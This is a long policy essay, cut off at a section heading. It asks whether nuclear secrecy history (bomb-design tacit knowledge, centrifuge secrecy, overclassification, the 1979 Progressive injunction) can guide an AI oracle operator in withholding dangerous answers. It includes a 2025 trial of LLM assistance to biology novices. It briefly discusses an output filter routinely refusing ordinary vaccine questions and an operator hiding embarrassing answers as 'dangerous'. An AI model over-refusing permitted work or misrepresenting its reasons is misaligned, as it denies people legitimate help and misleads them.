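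The wartime scientists underestimated how much work it would take to design the bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be easy once the plutonium was ready. Oppenheimer wrote in 1942 that three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The laboratory ended up with hundreds of times as many people, mostly because of engineering problems that had looked simple from the outside.

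MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers had programs of up to a million lines and the world's most powerful computers, yet they said the programs only approximated an explosion. One estimated that the programs covered 95% of the physics at best and sometimes 50%. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured power of a test. They therefore had to judge which parts of a calculation to trust, and they learned to do this by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing test results. One designer had tried to write this knowledge down in a secret textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic". A newcomer needed about five years to become useful, and in the late 1980s the United States had perhaps 50 to 70 fully experienced designers.

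The factories had the same difficulty. An experienced source told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the documentation had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical copy, and that workers learned to fill the gaps themselves.

Countries that tried to copy an existing bomb also found that documents were not enough. Even with Fuchs's description of the American bomb, the Soviet designers struggled to reproduce it. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, and officials wondered why he wanted so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said the stolen information had not much reduced the experimental work. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. Planners in 1944 expected the whole atomic research establishment to need a staff of under 400, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial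 workers. The British bomb took five years, longer than the original project, and differed from the one it was meant to copy. American officials said China gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistan still took several years to master.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme collected the published literature, obtained relevant computer programs and imported specialised machines from Western companies, but it had too few skilled people to use them. It began in the mid-1970s and had not produced a weapon when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991.

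Leaked documents therefore seem to shorten the search for a method more than the work of carrying it out. The Soviets could pursue fewer approaches at once because they knew which had worked. Documents are also more useful to people with related skills, such as those from a country with a nuclear power industry, while an untrained reader might get nowhere. Keeping documents secret would then matter most against capable rivals, who would probably succeed eventually without them.

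The designers interviewed had a motive to stress their own judgement, because their laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests and argued that they needed tests to maintain that judgement. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of judgement, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. Most of the interviewees, however, had worked only on sophisticated weapons, and a simple bomb tolerates more error. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could discover, every foreign programme's first test had succeeded, and they acknowledged that this counted against a strong version of their argument.

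The histories also make it hard to separate the difficulty of designing a bomb from that of making fissile material, because almost every country had to do both at once. The Livermore laboratory was an exception because it could use American material and Los Alamos's documents when it opened in 1952. Its first two tests still failed badly in 1953, and a third in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. But these failures don't clearly show how hard it is to copy a bomb, since Livermore had deliberately tried a different approach from Los Alamos.

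In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two researchers wrote that nothing they had found ruled out people building a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, had argued in the 1970s that someone who obtained fissile material would need little else that was hard to get. He later co-wrote a more cautious analysis that stressed experience and skill. Nobody has tested either opinion. The question would become urgent if fissile material went on sale illegally, because secrecy about design would then protect much more than it does while the material is scarce.

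### Secrecy about making the material

Fissile material is scarce partly because it is hard to make, and the United States and its allies tried to keep it scarce by withholding knowledge of how to make it. If they succeeded even in part, some of the effect usually credited to scarcity was due to secrecy.

The gas centrifuge made secrecy especially important. According to a passage quoted by Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, the wartime enrichment effort used nearly three times as much electricity as the industrial city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant that could supply one bomb a year would have fit in a school cafeteria, and by 2014 one might have cost as little as $20 million. In 1959 C. L. Marshall, the director of classification at the Atomic Energy Commission, explained in *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge* that the design had to be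 secret because an unfriendly nation could use it to enrich uranium with little energy.

Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* recounts how the United States stopped Brazil from buying West German centrifuges in 1954. In 1960 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to keep the technology secret. Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* reports that John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that secrecy could hold back scientific progress but thought it "worth trying".

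A report by the Commission's contractor Union Carbide supports the modest claim that secrecy can slow a country down. According to the National Security Archive's summary, even a relatively undeveloped country could build a small secret plant, but it would need help from a more experienced country to do so quickly. Pakistan later got that help through Khan's theft. If the theft saved Pakistan years of work, secrecy would otherwise have delayed it by that long.

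Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that secrecy no longer achieves much. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help. Kemp drew on the history of centrifuge work in 20 countries, 14 of which acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He concluded that access to the technology had stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. He also found that existing policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes, according to MIT News.

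Kemp's count shows that countries could succeed despite secrecy, but not how much sooner they would have succeeded without it. The count might also miss governments that judged enrichment too hard and gave up. The 1960 agreement came with export controls, and countries also faced diplomatic pressure and the influence of alliances in the same years, so no comparable group of countries experienced these pressures without the secrecy. The former diplomat Peter Jenkins observes that the American nuclear community has argued since 1945 over whether to restrict technology or to change what governments want. A reasonable guess is that secrecy about enrichment delayed states without foreign help by some years, and that secrecy about bomb design caused a shorter delay, but the record is not enough to calculate either delay.

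### What a reader still needs after the answer

Michael Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal, gives an admittedly incomplete list of what a state needs to build a bomb: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, money, building and test sites, and institutions that can run a large project. An oracle could supply none of the physical items. An operator could ask of any dangerous answer what the reader would still lack after reading it.

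| Answer | What the reader still needs | What protects people besides secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon design | Fissile material, a skilled team, equipment and money | Control of the material |
| A cheaper way to enrich uranium | Uranium, equipment, engineers and money | Export controls and inspections |
| How to make a dangerous pathogen | Laboratory skill, equipment and some money | The difficulty of the work, and defences such as vaccines |
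| A working attack on a flaw in common software | A computer and access to a target | Repair, once the maker knows about the flaw |
| A fast method of breaking a common cipher | A computer and intercepted messages | Replacement of the cipher |

If an oracle gave a customer a correct nuclear weapon design, the customer could not use it without material that governments guard and count, so the leak would be serious but not immediately dangerous. An answer about enrichment could do more harm, even though it describes no weapon, because it would make that material easier to obtain. An operator with limited time to check nuclear answers should therefore spend more of it on answers about producing the material than a simple ranking by subject would suggest. The scarcity of material protects best against terrorist groups, which have no industry of their own, and least against a state that already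 enriches uranium for power stations.

Biology has no material that is scarce the way plutonium is. Organisms reproduce, and ordinary hospitals and universities own much of the equipment that a laboratory needs. The main obstacle is practical skill, so preventing misuse depends more on secrecy than it does for a nuclear design. It also matters who is asking, since a trained virologist might be able to do far more with the same answer than a student with a grudge.

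Someone who reads a description of a software flaw must still write a program to exploit it. If an oracle also wrote the program, an attacker would need only a computer and a vulnerable target, both of which are easy to find. Until the maker repairs the flaw and users install the repair, only secrecy protects most targets, though owners who know about the flaw can disconnect their systems.

A cipher scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Suppose the oracle found a fast way to recover keys. The method might fit in a few pages of mathematics, and anyone who understood them, or had the oracle write a program, could start reading any messages they had intercepted. Organisations can replace a cipher, but this may take years, and a new cipher won't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, which only keeping the method secret can protect.

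If the method needed a very large number of specialised chips, however, few governments or companies could use it, because the chips would be scarce in much the way that enriched uranium is. Several of the proposals that Hatz reviewed would control advanced chips the way fissile material is controlled. But if the method ran on a laptop, only the method itself could be controlled.

Secrecy is the only barrier to a cipher break that runs on ordinary computers, and to a software attack until the flaw is repaired, but it is one of several barriers for the biological and nuclear answers. Answers that can be used without special materials or equipment are also short and easy to pass on, and a rival's system could find a mathematical result without a laboratory. Control of nuclear material could keep working even when nuclear secrecy failed repeatedly, but if a cipher break became known, that alone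 would be enough to cause the damage.

### Whether an oracle can coach the missing skill

The ranking assumes that the oracle gives information and the reader must bring the skill. That may be too simple, because an oracle, unlike a document, can coach the reader as an experienced colleague would. It can answer follow-up questions, look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. If coaching gave novices the skill, biological answers would rank much closer to answers about software attacks.

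Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, gave them four hours of training in how to use AI models, and then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without output filters. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory with no human instruction.

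The participants worked on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They handled small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a type of virus not known to cause disease, and measured genetic material. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the middle three tasks. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

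Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. AI's clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

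In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI also got further through the procedures, and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of them completed the step than people without AI.

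The models seem to have been unable to supply practical experience. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like. During the study, the AI users became less likely to believe that the models were helping, while the other group increasingly thought that AI would have helped them. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and novices may not have known enough to notice the errors.

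The trial's designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the main sequence. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the main result does not show that AI gave no help. Participants worked in a ready-made laboratory with the materials supplied, which removed obstacles that a real attacker would face. But they had only eight weeks, could not use AI outside the sessions and had no system built to guide them through the work. The newest model, Claude Opus 4.1, became available only four days before the trial ended. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, provided part of the funding and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

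The result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most novices into competent virologists within two months. It is weak evidence about a much more capable oracle, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. Five people succeeded without AI, and restricting an oracle would not have changed what they learned from the open internet.

Better models could lower the barrier in two ways. An oracle that watched the work through a camera could correct a user's technique as a supervisor does, whereas 40% of the trial's AI users never showed a model an image. Machines could also do some of the handling. In nuclear work, MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that digital computers had replaced rooms of people with mechanical calculators, and they cautioned that the line between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as machines take over skills. Iraq's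 experience suggests that buying machines does not remove the need for people who can use them, but Iraq had no expert to ask at every step.

An oracle might help trained people sooner than it helps novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and fit a suggestion into work they already understand. This is a problem for an operator who gives biological answers only to customers from established laboratories. Those customers are easier to identify and have better reasons to ask, but they already have the skill and equipment, so the answer might be all that a dishonest customer lacks.

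## What secrecy costs and how information is released

A filter that keeps an answer from a dishonest customer also keeps it from honest ones. The case for copying nuclear secrecy therefore depends on its fifth premise, that withholding information does less harm than it prevents. The strongest support from nuclear history comes from 1940, when a small group of physicists kept a few papers out of print and did little harm. The harm grew once governments took over and classified millions of documents.

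### The physicists' silence

In February 1939 Szilard began asking other physicists to hold back their results on fission. Under the proposal, as Quist describes it, physicists would submit papers to a journal as usual, to establish that they were first, and ask the editor to delay printing them. Most American and British physicists and the main journals' editors were willing, but the French team was hard to reach, some Americans saw no need, and the plan lapsed. In April 1940 Szilard's group raised the subject with the government's uranium committee. An admiral at the meeting suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, and the government left it to them. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review fission papers before publication. It sent the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers, and journals would print them later with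 their original dates.

This arrangement did little harm because authors kept their claim to a discovery and the colleagues best able to use it could still read about it. Secrecy within the group did more harm. Quist thinks that Breit's own secretiveness about one line of bomb research, together with the uranium committee's failure to circulate the British report of 1941, probably delayed the American bomb significantly.

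The physicists withheld two important papers. One, by Louis Turner of Princeton, explained how a reactor could make plutonium. A few weeks later, a journal printed the Berkeley paper on neptunium, which made withholding Turner's paper less useful and drew a protest from the British embassy. The other withheld paper reported the American finding that graphite works well in a reactor because carbon absorbs few neutrons.

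Quist treats the carbon paper as a rare success for secrecy about basic science. In one chapter he suggests only that the paper might have changed the German programme, but in a note to a later chapter he writes that German research would probably have been much more successful if its scientists had seen it. Mark and Scher quote the weaker claim in their analysis of whether the government could legally classify AI research.

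Historians have since challenged the story behind both versions. In the usual account, the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite badly in January 1941, leaving air gaps between the bricks and overlooking traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons. Patrick Park of Princeton University and his colleagues argue in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) that Bothe's graphite contained more boron than any that Fermi considered in his American experiments, so it really was unsuitable. According to the summary by the journal's publisher, EPJ, Fermi's own tests in January 1941 were just as discouraging. The Americans succeeded because later that year they found an exceptionally pure raw material, a petroleum coke from Pennsylvania.

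If Park and his colleagues are right, the withheld paper could not have given Germany a working reactor with the graphite it had. The paper might still have encouraged German scientists to look for purer graphite, so the silence may have helped a little, but it probably did not decide the outcome. Physics Today's *The Elusive Truth of Farm Hall* describes the historian Mark Walker's 1989 explanation that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project because its officials and scientists believed that nobody could build a bomb in time to use it in the war. Historians generally think the secretly recorded conversations of captured German physicists confirm this explanation. The 1940 silence is therefore good evidence that a short, voluntary secret among specialists can impose little burden, but weak evidence that it can stop a rival.

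### Slower research and hidden errors

The harms of a larger secrecy system are easier to describe than to measure. In *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, Quist argues that secrecy makes outsiders repeat work already done and prevents ideas from passing between fields. A 1946 report on American wartime science concluded that enemy scientists had often discovered closely guarded techniques independently, and that secrecy had merely slowed American production. Later that year the government released its wartime research on microwave electronics and computers, and the release reportedly widened the country's lead in both.

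Most of this evidence is the opinion of scientists and officials, many of whom wanted more freedom to publish. The Manhattan Project also produced excellent results under severe secrecy. Quist attributes this to the project employing most of the world's leading nuclear scientists, so the people best able to use a discovery were already inside. An oracle's operator would find this harder to arrange, because a question about medicine might interest thousands of specialists the operator had never heard of.

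Errors also last longer when few people can look for them. Secrecy contributed to the British navy's choice of an inferior system for aiming its ships' guns in 1912 and 1913, and the navy suffered severely for the mistake at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. In a smaller example, Park and his colleagues found that American and German scientists both used an incorrect value for how carbon scatters neutrons in their wartime work. Quist adds that the few people cleared to review a secret report may include nobody with the right expertise.

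Secrecy can also prevent voters from judging their government. In the 1960 presidential election, John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" that supposedly favoured the Soviet Union. American spy flights had produced evidence against the gap, but the government could not use it to answer him because the flights were secret. Kennedy won very narrowly, and Quist thinks classification may have affected the result. He also blames unnecessary secrecy about radioactive fallout for much of the public's loss of trust in the Atomic Energy Commission.

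The direct costs of secrecy were about $5.2 billion in the 2000 financial year, including $0.9 billion in industry. The government spent only about $213 million of this on managing classification, which includes deciding what to classify. Quist suggests that spending more on these decisions might reduce the total, because every classified document needs years of storage, guards and cleared readers.

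### Too many secrets

Congress created a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan in 1994 to examine government secrecy. The Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification*, part of its 1997 report, gives a very rough count of 3.5 million classification actions in 1995. Estimates of how much classification was unnecessary varied widely. The government's oversight office put the share of needlessly classified documents at 1% to 10%. In 1985 the staff of two House subcommittees had proposed rules under which about nine-tenths of classified material would no longer qualify for classification. Rodney McDaniel, a former senior official at the National Security Council, thought only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets.

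The two figures measure somewhat different things, since the House staff were proposing a stricter standard. The commission did not think a precise figure would help, and relied more on what its staff had seen. One intelligence agency had classified a memo that invited employees' families to visit, because the person who signed it worked under cover. Leaving out the name would have solved the problem. When the staff asked why certain briefing slides were secret, one answer was "I'm not sure".

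Justice Potter Stewart wrote that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". The commission took up his remark because many officials thought the system classified too much and still failed to protect the most important secrets. The commission did not measure this perception, but the mechanism is plausible. People who often see trivial documents stamped secret have less reason to take care with the next stamped document. An oracle's output filter could have the same effect. If it regularly refused ordinary questions about vaccines, honest doctors would learn to reword their questions or switch to a less careful company's oracle.

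Herbert Lin, a security policy researcher, explains in *A Proposal to Reduce Government* (2015) that officials err towards secrecy because they are likely to face criticism for failing to protect something sensitive but unlikely to face it for classifying too much. Judging possible harm also takes time, so busy officials find it safer to classify. Secrecy can shield a controversial policy from debate as well.

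Reducing the number of officials who can classify information has not helped much. Unredacted's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013) quotes a 1976 CIA study, according to which the government cut the number of classifiers from 1.5 million in 1957 to 55,000 in 1971 without a corresponding fall in new classified paper. By 1995 fewer than 5,400 people could classify information originally, but about three million could do so derivatively, and these derivative classifiers accounted for 94% of classification actions.

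Unlike government officials, managers at an AI company have a reason to loosen the filter, because each unnecessary refusal may annoy a paying customer. After a scandal, however, the company might withhold far too much to protect its reputation. It might also withhold an embarrassing answer by calling it dangerous, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

### How nuclear information comes out

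The first policy for releasing the Manhattan Project's research came from a committee under Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves. In 1945 it argued that concealing scientific information could not contribute to national security in the long term. The committee thought that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that the same control would weaken the country "disastrously" over perhaps 20 years.

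Reactor science benefited most from this approach. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission noted that it was hard to recruit scientists who believed they could never publish, and that opening up broad areas of research would help. Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology in 1953, and the 1954 Act allowed private companies to own reactors, which required officials to release much of the underlying science. American and Soviet engineers exchanged information at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955. Afterwards the physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner warned that the United States would struggle to stay ahead if the Soviet Union learned everything the Americans knew and revealed little in return.

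Officials can release information by document or by subject. Reviewing individual documents is slow. In 1988 and 1989, reviewers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant checked 342 documents on an enrichment method and averaged 17 minutes per document, or about 50 pages an hour. Some agencies told the Moynihan Commission that line-by-line review cost a dollar or more per page, according to its *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access*. If several agencies had contributed to a document, each had to review it, with no deadline.

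Declassifying a whole subject can allow many documents to be released at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Secrecy Policy Relaxed, a Bit* describes a small example. The Defense Department announced that it would no longer treat the past presence of retired weapons at closed sites in the United States as secret. This information appeared in so many old records that it had repeatedly delayed their release.

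In the 1990s the Energy Department spent 13 months on the first fundamental review of its classification policy. Scientists, historians and other specialists took part alongside security officers, and the department invited public comment. The draft recommended ending secrecy for several subjects. A 1995 National Research Council report went further, recommending that the department classify information only if the benefits clearly outweighed the costs. That rule is close to the fifth premise, except that officials would compare benefits and costs each time instead of assuming the result.

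Most ordinary government secrets are supposed to expire. Under President Clinton's 1995 order, agencies had to release documents after 25 years unless an exemption applied. Restricted Data has no expiry date because Congress, not the president, made it secret, and the Energy Department obtained a waiver from the 25-year rule for this reason. The nature of the information also helps explain the difference, since a military plan loses most of its value once the operation is over, but a bomb design from 1945 would still work.

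According to History News Network, Energy Department officials became concerned that the automatic release of other agencies' records, including State Department files, had made unmarked nuclear weapons data public. In 1998 Congress passed the Kyl-Lott Amendment, which required agencies either to certify that a set of files was highly unlikely to contain nuclear secrets or to have trained reviewers check every page. Born-secret information therefore made ordinary documents harder to release, because any of them might contain a nuclear fact that nobody had marked.

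### Deliberation and the victims of openness

In a 2021 study of early attempts to control the bomb internationally, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argued that secrecy damaged political judgement as well as science. From 1944 to 1951, governments and scientists seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed extreme. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt during the war. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work.

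The plan failed. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe list excessive secrecy among the causes, along with Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty and American domestic politics. Secrecy limited who could think about the problem in advance. Harry Truman, who had to decide whether to use the bomb, received a full briefing on it only after he became president in April 1945. Secrecy also undermined trust, because the Soviet government had learned from its spies that its allies were hiding the project.

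It is uncertain how much this contributed to the plan's failure. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and greater openness would not have removed that objection. The effect on deliberation is better established, but governments could have consulted more widely without publishing a design. Hiding the bomb's existence caused most of the political damage, but most of the protection came from secrecy about how to build it.

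Openness can also harm people who seldom take part in the debate. If a published method enables an attack, the people killed will not be the scientists who gained from reading it. The Moynihan Commission, which wanted far more openness, observed widespread agreement that information useful for making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons needs protection. Publication also cannot be undone, whereas an operator can release a withheld answer later. This favours waiting when nobody understands an answer well, but waiting can also do irreversible harm, for example when a patient dies for lack of a withheld treatment.

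### Cures, volume and mistakes

Nuclear officials could separate most of the useful science from the weapons, since a power station does not need a warhead design. An oracle's answer about a pathogen might contain the cure and the danger in the same paragraph. Suppose publishing an answer would save 2,000 lives a year but create a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that killed ten million people. The expected deaths would be 1,000 a year, fewer than the lives saved. If the chance were one in 1,000, the expected deaths would be 10,000 a year and the operator should withhold the answer, but nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten.

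The operator could sometimes avoid the choice by releasing the treatment without the reasoning behind it. Doctors and regulators would then need evidence that it worked, some of which might reveal the dangerous part of the reasoning. A committee of cleared specialists could check the evidence for them, much as Breit's committee shared papers with a limited group, but it could do this only for a few important treatments, not for thousands of minor findings.

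The volume of answers is the next difficulty. Suppose an oracle gives 100 million answers a day and its filter withholds one in 10,000. Reviewers would receive 10,000 answers daily, and at Oak Ridge's rate of 17 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 520 full-time staff. A large company could afford that. Reviewing every withheld answer again each year would take roughly 520 more people for each year of accumulated answers, or more than 5,000 after a decade. Answers may be shorter than the Oak Ridge documents, but the Oak Ridge reviewers had the advantage of a single subject and written guidance. Grouping similar answers would greatly reduce the work, which is the strongest argument for deciding by subject.

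Another AI could do much of the reviewing, but it might have the same blind spots as the oracle, especially if the company trained both systems in similar ways. People would still need to check a sample.

Some withheld answers will also be wrong. Hansen's team at Cambridge could find the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code because both were public. If an oracle's operator hid a flawed answer about a pathogen, vaccine researchers with clearance might waste months on it, and nobody outside could tell them why it failed. The operator might also keep hiding a harmless method. Before withholding an answer for years, the operator should have someone test whether it is correct, although testing a dangerous method creates its own risks.

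### When to let an answer out

An operator needs a rule for ending secrecy as well as one for starting it. The operator could set an expiry date, review each answer periodically, or release an answer once others have found it independently.

| Rule | Advantage | Weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Needs no further decision | The danger may outlast the date | Software flaws, after a repair |
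| Periodic review | Can take account of new defences | Backlogs, and reviewers who prefer secrecy | Ciphers and a few serious biological answers |
| Independent rediscovery | Ends secrecy when it has stopped giving an advantage | One rival's discovery does not make an answer public | Scientific results with useful applications |

American experience suggests that fixed release dates work better than promises to review documents later. Rules that Reagan signed in 1982 let officials mark a document for release whenever its agency decided, without setting a date, and by 1992 they had marked 95% of new classified documents that way. The Moynihan Commission estimated that agencies held more than 1.5 billion classified pages over 25 years old. Reading them all at 50 pages an hour would take about 15,000 person-years. The National Security Archive, a research group that requests government records,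 says that one presidential library told it to expect a 12-year wait before a review of its request could begin.

Automatic release after 25 years has worked better. The PIDB, a board that advises the president on declassification, credits it with the release of more than a billion pages, but also says that fixed timelines now get in the way of releasing the most important records first. The commission had proposed a compromise, according to a summary by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Secrecy would end after ten years unless an agency certified that it was still necessary, and after 30 unless the agency could show that disclosure would cause demonstrable harm. The people who wanted to keep a secret would therefore have to justify it.

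An oracle's operator could use the same principle with much shorter periods. A software flaw might stay secret for 90 days, extended only if the maker showed that it needed more time to finish the repair. A cipher break might stay secret until the main users had replaced the cipher. Secrecy for answers about pathogens should probably not expire automatically, since there may still be no vaccine on the date set.

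It is easier to test whether AI models can rediscover a withheld answer than it was to test whether physicists could. An operator could download each new open-weight model and ask it the withheld questions on its own computers, where rivals would not see them. But a precise question may reveal the discovery. If the model answers only when told the right method, outsiders without that hint may still be years away. The operator should start with vague questions and record how much help the model needs. A failed test would also prove little, because better questions might have succeeded.

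Even when a rival clearly has the answer, publishing it immediately could do harm by confirming it and drawing everyone's attention to it. The operator could first tell the people who can prepare a defence, such as vaccine laboratories or the maker of a program, and publish later. It would have no reason to delay publishing the harmless parts of the answer.

The operator must also decide what to store in the meantime. The government has to keep its secret documents because it may need the information again, but an oracle could probably regenerate a withheld answer on request. The operator could delete the answer and keep only the question, the date and the reason for withholding it, which would leave much less for a thief to steal. However, a later version of the oracle might give a different answer, and without the original, reviewers could not tell whether withholding it had been a mistake.

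## The 1979 Progressive case

The argument for copying nuclear secrecy finally assumes that the law permits it. The main obstacle is the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. In 1979, the Energy Department tried to stop *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge weighed First Amendment protection against nuclear secrecy and sided with the government, but the case ended before a higher court ruled on his reasoning.

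### Morland's article

*The Progressive* is a left-wing political magazine from Madison, Wisconsin, which then had a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Sam Day, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Day thought the mystique around the hydrogen bomb kept the public out of decisions about the arms race, and he wanted to dispel it.

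Morland was a former air force officer with an economics degree and a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading, interviewing Energy Department officials and visiting weapons factories and museums, usually after explaining who he was. He had no clearance and saw no secret documents, although someone may have let a secret slip in conversation. He also consulted Alexander DeVolpi and Theodore Postol, two of the physicists who later wrote *Born Secret*, who could talk freely because they knew no secrets about the weapon.

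In February 1979 Day sent a draft to several reviewers. DeVolpi and colleagues found that it contained serious technical errors and lacked the measurements a designer would need. They thought a country starting from the article would still have to spend billions of dollars. Most of them considered it harmless, but George Stanford worried that removing the mystique might prompt a government to begin research it would not otherwise have started. Day replied that mystique does not deter a government that has the industry and the desire. Another reviewer gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the magazine not to print the article and then passed the draft to the Energy Department.

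According to Judge Robert Warren in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the editors sent their own copy to the department on 27 February and asked it to check the technical details. On 1 and 2 March, officials told them that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would injure the United States and help other nations. They offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The magazine's lawyer replied on 7 March that it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the next day. The only federal judge in Madison withdrew because he was a friend of the magazine, so the case went to Warren in Milwaukee. On 9 March he issued a temporary restraining order, which banned publication until he could hear both sides properly.

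### Prior restraint and its exceptions

Such an order is a prior restraint, because it forbids speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints. A writer prosecuted after publication has at least been heard, and readers can judge whether the government was right to object, but a successful restraint keeps the text from them.

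The Supreme Court set out the main exception in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). It threw out an order closing down a scandal sheet, but said that a government at war could still stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of soldiers.

Forty years later the court applied the same principle to the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of American decisions about Vietnam that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had obtained. The justices voted six to three against stopping publication, but the majority did not agree on a single test. The best-known test comes from Justice Potter Stewart, who asked whether disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people.

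The government wanted a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the lawsuit is decided. To grant one, Warren had to find that the government was reasonably likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without it. He also had to consider the public interest and the harm to the magazine. He did not have to make a final ruling on whether the article was illegal.

### Warren's reasons for the injunction

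Warren granted the injunction on 26 March. He held that the Atomic Energy Act applied to the magazine, because publishing an article counts as "communicating" Restricted Data, and that the Act was neither too vague nor too broad to enforce. He also found that the editors had reason to believe that publication would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. He explained little about how he inferred what they believed, but officials had twice warned them of this, which would not have happened to a company whose oracle had just produced a new answer.

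Warren also considered the statute the most important difference between this case and the Pentagon Papers case, in which the government had no specific law to rely on. He added that the Vietnam study described events from three to twenty years earlier, and that the government had given no cogent reason to suppress it beyond possible embarrassment. But he concluded that the danger from Morland's article would have justified an injunction even without a statute. This could be the most far-reaching part of the ruling for an oracle, since no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act covers pathogens or software flaws.

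Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, and that a country would need heavy industry and gifted scientists to use it. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. Only five countries had one 26 years after the first American test, which he took as a sign that the secret was harder to find than the magazine claimed. He compared publication to revealing troop movements in wartime, the exception in *Near*, because a nuclear war could now begin without warning.

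The comparison with a troopship's sailing date is weak on timing. An enemy who learns the date can sink the ship that week, but one government witness wrote that the existing powers had taken from two to nine years to get from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Warren found that the article "could" shorten that period for some countries, and he called the resulting damage immediate. He also wrote of the "likelihood" of such damage, whereas Stewart had asked whether it would surely follow.

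He then reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, while a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy, so he thought that removing them would do the magazine little harm.

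Warren was uneasy about his decision and tried to avoid making it. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court agreement, and he offered to appoint five mediators: two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. They would have had ten days to negotiate which passages to delete. According to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), the magazine's lawyers and editors unanimously refused because they did not regard their First Amendment rights as negotiable. Warren ordered the magazine to account for every copy of the article and to keep all notes, sketches and recordings of restricted information in a safe place.

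### The scientists' affidavits

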